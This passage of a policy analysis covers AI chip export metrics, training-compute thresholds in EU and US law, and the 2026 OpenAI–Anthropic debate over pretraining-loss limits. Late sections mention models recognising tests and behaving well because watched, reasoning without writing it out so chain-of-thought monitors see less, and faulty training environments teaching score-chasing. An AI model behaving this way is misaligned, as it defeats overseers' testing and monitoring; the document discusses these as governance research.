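Nvidia responded with the H20, the same silicon with much of its processing capacity switched off. It can do 74 trillion multiply-and-adds a second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. The disabled parts still count towards the area, so its density is only 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. The H20 therefore falls just under two thresholds, much as the 249-gram drones fall just under one.

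| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

### Why a slow chip was worth buying

By TPP the H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power, but it can be the better chip for running a finished model. A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The time this takes depends on *memory bandwidth*, the amount of data the chip can fetch in a second. Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth.

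Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. For each token, the H20 reads those 70 gigabytes in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 only about half a millisecond. For a single user, the H20 can therefore generate up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48.

The H20's advantage disappears when a company serves many people at once, because each time the chip reads the parameters, it can use them for every user. In this example, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at nearly 300. The H100 is also much faster at training. But the H20 was much more useful than one would expect from its TPP, and it became more useful as models started to write at length before replying.

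The Power Mac was a false positive and the H20 was a false negative, and they needed different fixes. An ordinary desktop had become fast enough to exceed a fixed limit, so the government could raise the limit. That took some paperwork and a six-month wait, and it ended control of every machine between the old limit and the new one, whatever military work those machines could do. A lower TPP limit would have caught the H20, but Nvidia could have cut the processing again and kept the memory, so the bureau had to measure something else.

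### Memory bandwidth and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with the same memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the government let sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A company that designs a chip to fit a rule exactly takes the risk that the rule will change, but this was the third change in under three years, and chips take years to design.

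In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added memory bandwidth to its rules and made much stronger chips eligible for review. It agreed to consider applications for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's and 6.7 times the H20's, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit. As in August 2000, officials seem to have chosen which machines to allow and then set the limit just above them.

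The extra measurements add to exporters' paperwork. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, applicants must state a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link bandwidth and peak power, and explain any changes to its specifications. Officials in 2006 thought this kind of data too awkward to collect. The bureau uses the numbers only to decide how it reviews an application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

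### Counting a whole data centre

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule that counts machines together rather than separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. The limit equals about 758 H200s or 5,070 H20s, so a customer can't avoid it by choosing weaker chips. An earlier rule, of January 2025, would have capped some buyers at 26.9 million TPP a year, but the government never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn most of it.

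The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary considers the risk of diversion unusually high in those countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the limit may still change.

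Businesses felt the effects within days. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian operators were looking for American customers for Nvidia's newer B300 chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). No choice of metric can solve the separate problem of smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the controls.

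The total is also a limit on speed, while AI laws count the operations in a training run, so a customer can reach a legal threshold by running the chips for longer. At full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about five months. A Chinese company could presumably also rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting the order would remove some of the hazard, because the company would have trouble training a single model without fast links between the sites. But it would do little to hinder a company that wanted to run copies of a finished model, since each copy can work on its own.

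## Training compute in European and American AI law

The European Union imposes stricter duties for AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and three American states do so above 10²⁶. Developers have to estimate a model's total because no meter measures it.

### Estimating a training run

For each token of training text, a language model multiplies every parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text,

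training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

or nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which came out that December, is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and only those 37 billion enter the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is

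6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the European threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from chip time. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, which are rated at 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, they would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula gives 35% of that, which is a normal share because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A developer who assumed 50% of full speed would report 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the same model.

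Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they think the details matter little as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 40% error equals about three months of growth. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

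Outsiders can repeat the calculation for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 because Meta and DeepSeek published the inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them for their leading models, so researchers have to guess from hints about chips, costs and schedules. DJI's customers found out within weeks that their drones were three grams too heavy, but if a company trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and reported 0.9 × 10²⁵, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Bunching under a threshold is also hard to detect when so few developers publish a figure.

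### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers whose models pose *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union. Providers in the second group must notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

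The Act defines systemic risk by *high-impact capabilities*, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption at the same time. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, explains that the provider has to demonstrate that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

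The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ that the threshold would otherwise miss, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses use the model. The Commission could have considered DeepSeek-V3 on these grounds. American state laws have no such provision, so they don't cover a model below their threshold, however capable it is.

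The 2025 guidelines clarified which operations count toward the Act's compute threshold. A recital of the Act mentions pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of *synthetic data* (text that a model writes for use in training), and the guidelines broadly include whatever adds to the model's capabilities. They exclude purely diagnostic work such as testing, so checking a model more thoroughly doesn't bring it closer to the threshold.

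Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute normally becomes the modified model's legal provider and is responsible for it. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, equivalent to retraining the whole model on 5.2 trillion tokens. Hardly any customer uses that much. The rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests is dangerous and takes far less compute than the threshold.

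The Commission can change the threshold by *delegated act*, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the figure automatically. The paper also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*.

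### 10²⁶ in American orders, statutes and bills

The American threshold began with President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. Companies using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. No model on the market had reached that figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model could do harm that a chatbot of the same size couldn't.

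The order also covered computing clusters that had fast links between machines and could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would need less than 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10²⁶ figure.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a small gap found in the EU threshold, which mentions only floating-point operations. A developer who switched to integer (whole-number) arithmetic could argue that its total under the EU rule was zero. Nearly all AI training now uses floating-point operations, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change.

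According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to use 10²⁶ operations. The definition seems to exclude a business that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, since it has not used that much compute itself. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called the threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that some powerful models might escape it.

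New York's RAISE Act originally also covered *distilled* models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition.

Members of Congress have mostly copied it too. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply above 10²⁶ operations and count later training similarly. It would override closely related state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a different authority would enforce the same threshold. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI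 Act instead defines a frontier model by what it can do, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains.

### Anthropic's 10²⁵ and David Sacks

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who have either large AI revenues or a very large research budget. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

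David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, asked on X whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier. He wrote that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later argued, on 30 November, that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The EconoTimes article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

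Sacks is right about compute alone. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. But Anthropic's framework applies only if the company is also large. If the bill keeps that condition, a start-up could train at 10²⁵ operations every month and remain exempt until its revenue or spending was large enough to meet it.

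The dispute over the threshold also drew attention away from the duties attached to it. Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would need a court's approval to block a model. So Anthropic's bill would set a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act but impose lighter duties on the companies it covered. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this combination for a crude proxy.

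### Heim and Koessler against the critics

Heim and Koessler's best argument for compute is that a company can estimate it before training a model, because it has to budget for the run. A regulator can then ask about security before there is a model to steal. Compute is also easy to calculate, and training runs that use more of it cost more, so any company that reaches the threshold can probably afford some testing.

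Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) makes a related case from the point of view of start-ups. If regulators dropped the threshold and looked directly for dangerous skills, they would have to test every new model, at great expense, and would nearly always find nothing. The article therefore proposes using compute only to decide which models to test.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, had criticized these thresholds that July in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Beyond Training* summarizes her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much also depends on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands how existing laws use the threshold, which is mostly to determine who has to report and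 run tests.

That answers the complaint about false positives better than the one about false negatives. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the compute, yet it did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. A regulator relying on the 10²⁵ threshold alone would have examined Llama and ignored the stronger DeepSeek model. The difference in compute is partly because Meta chose a simple design that uses every parameter for every token, so comparing the two overstates how fast the whole field was improving.

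The Center for Data Innovation goes further and finds no strong technical basis for either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are more closely tied to risk than compute is. But they object that nobody can test a model before it exists and that the tests are hard to do well, so regulators still need a quick way to choose which developers to look at. They seem to be right about that, but their argument only supports using compute as a filter. It gives little guidance on where to set the threshold, and the critics' objections are harder to answer there.

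### More models above the line, stronger models below it

xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by the Center for Data Innovation. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean the number nearly doubles each year. Epoch had already counted more than 30 models from 12 developers above the European threshold by June 2025. The Center for Data Innovation objects that legislators meant to cover only a handful of systems.

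Meanwhile, better algorithms allow developers to reach a given level of ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a 2.8-fold fall each year. If the true figure is threefold, the time for a tenfold fall is

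t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need 10²⁵ in early 2029. The plausible range for this tenfold drop is 1.4 to 3.9 years. A later paper by Ho and other researchers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combined many benchmarks on one scale and found a somewhat faster rate of improvement, so the short end of the range deserves more weight than the long end.

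Suppose a company had trained a model with exactly 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, the month Grok 3 came out. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, another developer could match this one in December 2026 with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. By spring 2027, the compute needed would be below both. However, Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and people have used it since its release without it causing the kind of mass-casualty disaster that the American laws aim to prevent. A regulator might reasonably conclude that the American threshold was too strict from the start.

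Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on which skills legislators are worried about. If they are worried about skills that no model yet has, they should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, because new skills have usually appeared first in those runs. Transformer's article defends compute thresholds mainly for this purpose. If they are worried about a skill that models already have, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, they should lower the threshold, because each year a smaller training run is enough to produce that skill. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. The European definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suits the first purpose, while American laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which suits the second.

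Heim and Koessler add another reason to raise a threshold. Cheaper computing brings smaller companies over a fixed line, where the duties weigh on them more heavily and the regulator has more companies to supervise. The laws and proposals differ in how easily anyone could change the number:

| Law or proposal | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can raise or lower it |
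| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Officials reassess it every year, but legislators have to make the change |
| Federal bill of September 2025 | 10²⁶ | The energy secretary proposes a new definition and Congress has to approve it |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | A Commerce Department official can raise it but not lower it |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | An agency reviews it at least once a year |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is the source for the 2025 bill's rule. The FRONTIER Act would require the official to review the threshold at least every two years and choose the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. This provision is odder because the official could only raise the threshold, while those gains are the main reason to lower it. If dangerous models became possible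 at 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. In its framework, Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Ways to build a strong model with little training

In defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that general progress in algorithms helps everyone, and that a company that benefits from it isn't gaming the law. But a developer can keep its own training compute total low by using one of the four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify.

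The simplest way to build a capable model with little additional compute is to fine-tune an existing one, perhaps one that another company has released for free. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens of specialist text takes 4.2 × 10²² operations, less than half a percent of the European threshold. A developer can also reuse components, for instance by attaching the part of someone else's model that interprets images instead of training a new one. In both cases, someone has already done most of the training.

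*Model expansion* enlarges a small trained model, for instance by copying some of its layers, and then continues training, so the larger model doesn't have to relearn what the small one knew. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, doubles its size, and trains it on 3 trillion more. The two stages take 6 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴. Training the larger model on all 13 trillion tokens from the beginning would have taken 1.56 × 10²⁵. If the results were equally good, expansion would have reduced the training compute from well above the European threshold to just below it. If the developer treated the first stage as a separate model, it would report only 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is why the European and American rules both try to count training cumulatively.

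The Center for Data Innovation also points to methods that make a model smaller. *Pruning* removes parameters that contribute little, and *quantization* stores each parameter with fewer bits. The smaller model keeps much of the original's ability and runs on cheaper machines. Shrinking the model gives the original developer little legal advantage, since it has already reported the large one, but the small version can spread much further.

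Distillation is a harder problem because the student and teacher models can belong to different companies. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, it uses 8 × 10²³ operations, since generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on those answers takes another 4.2 × 10²³. Even if the student's developer counts both, as the European approach to synthetic data suggests it should, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, an eighth of the threshold. The student may still be nearly as good as the teacher at the tasks those answers cover. Anthropic wants developers to watch for rivals who copy their models this way. That would also help the regulator, but only if the teacher's owner notices the copying.

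The last method in Pistillo and Villalobos's list needs no extra training. A developer can let a finished model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it makes a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it uses 7.4 × 10¹⁸, or 200,000 times as many. None of these operations count towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* suggests that this method might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. It also finds that the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all leave out computation used to run a finished model.

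The extra cost provides some protection. Someone who needs a thousand attempts for each dangerous answer has to pay for all of them, and a cloud company may notice, whereas someone with a more heavily trained model might get the answer at once on a single machine. But the cost would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group that needs only a few answers.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

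In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model, so leaving it out made little difference. They also worried that developers who repeatedly retrain a model would have to keep recalculating. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern, since its post-training took about 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours, or 0.2%.

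In July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining, so a rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half of the model's total. DeepSeek reported later that year that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. The legislators' decision to include later training, against Heim and Koessler's advice, now looks prudent.

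The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The factor of 6 covers only that adjustment. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, the model generates four tokens for every token used in training. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so the total is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter for each token used in training, more than twice what the formula gives. A developer can also continue this training after release, so a model below the legal threshold at release may be above it months later.

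Another of Heim and Koessler's objections to a cumulative total has held up better. The research linking compute to performance, known as *scaling laws*, measured pretraining, so it gives no reason to think that 10²⁵ operations of practice on mathematics and programming problems add the same abilities, or the same hazards, as 10²⁵ operations of pretraining on internet text. European and American laws nevertheless count both equally toward the total.

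## Pretraining loss as a shared limit, proposed in November 2026

Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of a model's training turned out. It falls when a developer buys more chips or finds a better algorithm. Training compute counts the operations used in training, so it doesn't capture better algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures for the past four years and proposed that AI companies use loss to agree on limits. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own figures and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

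### Loss and perplexity, worked through

Suppose a model has read "She poured the tea" and the next words are "into a cup". Before each word, the model gives every word it knows a probability. It gives "into" 0.5, "a" 0.25 and "cup" 0.8. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a word the model was certain of costs 0, and a word it rated a one-in-a-million chance costs 13.8. The average over the three words is

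(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which here gives 2.15. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.15 equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.44 and a perplexity of 1.55. In practice, developers average the loss over a large sample of *held-out* text, which they keep out of the training data so that memorization can't lower the loss.

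Lower loss usually goes with greater ability because a model learns the easy things first, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, it can improve only on text that is hard to guess, such as the answer to a sum or a line of code that depends on a function defined 300 lines earlier. To guess those, it needs something like arithmetic or a grasp of the program. Even among the much smaller models of 2022, loss predicted behaviour better than model size or training compute did.

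*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the measure does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose one model always gives the right word a probability of 45% and a wrong word 55%. Its first guess is always wrong, and its loss is 0.80. A second model gives the right word a probability of 99% nine times out of ten, and 0.01% the tenth time. Its first guess is right 90% of the time, but its loss is higher, at 0.93.

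### OpenAI's curve and the common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most of the apparent variety in modern AI consists of ways to harness one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of the company's own code.

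In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining.

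It isn't clear how much of the bend reflects faster research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that two years of ordinary improvements arrived at once when it solved the problem in early 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the held-out sample is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

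Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, the company would reach that range in February or March 2027. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then, partly because models will more often recognise that someone is testing them.

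He therefore proposes *common limits*, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Loss suits this purpose in some ways. It stays informative even after models answer every question on a benchmark correctly, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. They can also watch it fall during a run, so they could stop at an agreed value.

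Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

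Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement gives no value for the first limit, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty. Downes (2026), whose commentary *People must remain in control of the future* shares the statement's title, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on an opening proposal, but no company can yet tell whether its next model would exceed the limit.

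### Anthropic's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post. Losses are comparable only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different text and units.

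| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
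| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. That training hardly shows in their losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is a larger model without that training. If the companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

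Those examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI was adding a new kind of training to nearly unchanged base models. Loss tracks capability better in Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 gives the loss and index score of seven Claude models from 2026, and the two measures rank the models in the same order with one exception. The unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5, which came out in September, but also a lower score. But Anthropic was improving both pretraining and post-training that year. Under a limit, companies could improve only post-training, so the relationship between loss and capability would probably look more like it did in 2024.

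The relationship between loss and capability has also changed at OpenAI. METR found that in 2026 the rise in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR published a tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

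### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. A lower loss means a more capable model, so a company that wanted to avoid the limit would try to make its loss look worse. It could, for example, change how the training software reduces its step size near the end of a run, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Either could raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. The company would give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A capability index would be harder to game this way, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score.

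Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity, since it gives some real words no chance at all, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose OpenAI's unreleased model gave a one-in-a-million chance to some symbol that makes up 1% of the tokens in the test, and did as well as before on the rest. Its loss would rise from 0.732 to

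0.99 × 0.732 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.86

which is close to that of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch most tricks of this kind by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company had hidden. But what counts as a trick may be unclear. Some developers might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and an auditor would have to decide whether its higher loss was a legitimate result of that training.

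### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put smaller, cheaper base models through much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks would be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which software scores a model, and a scoring mistake in one can teach the model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Anthropic has linked some of its recent incidents to faulty environments.

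He supports this with audit results for four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Anthropic's automated audit scores misaligned behaviour, and lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so it may have behaved well because it was being tested.

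OpenAI, by contrast, worries about models with lower loss, which it found can do more without writing out their reasoning. That leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, but replies that companies can also use stronger models as monitors. Neither company has shown which danger is larger. Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

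Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add outside evaluators who work inside the companies and a pause after each new model is finished. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

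### How much a limit would slow progress

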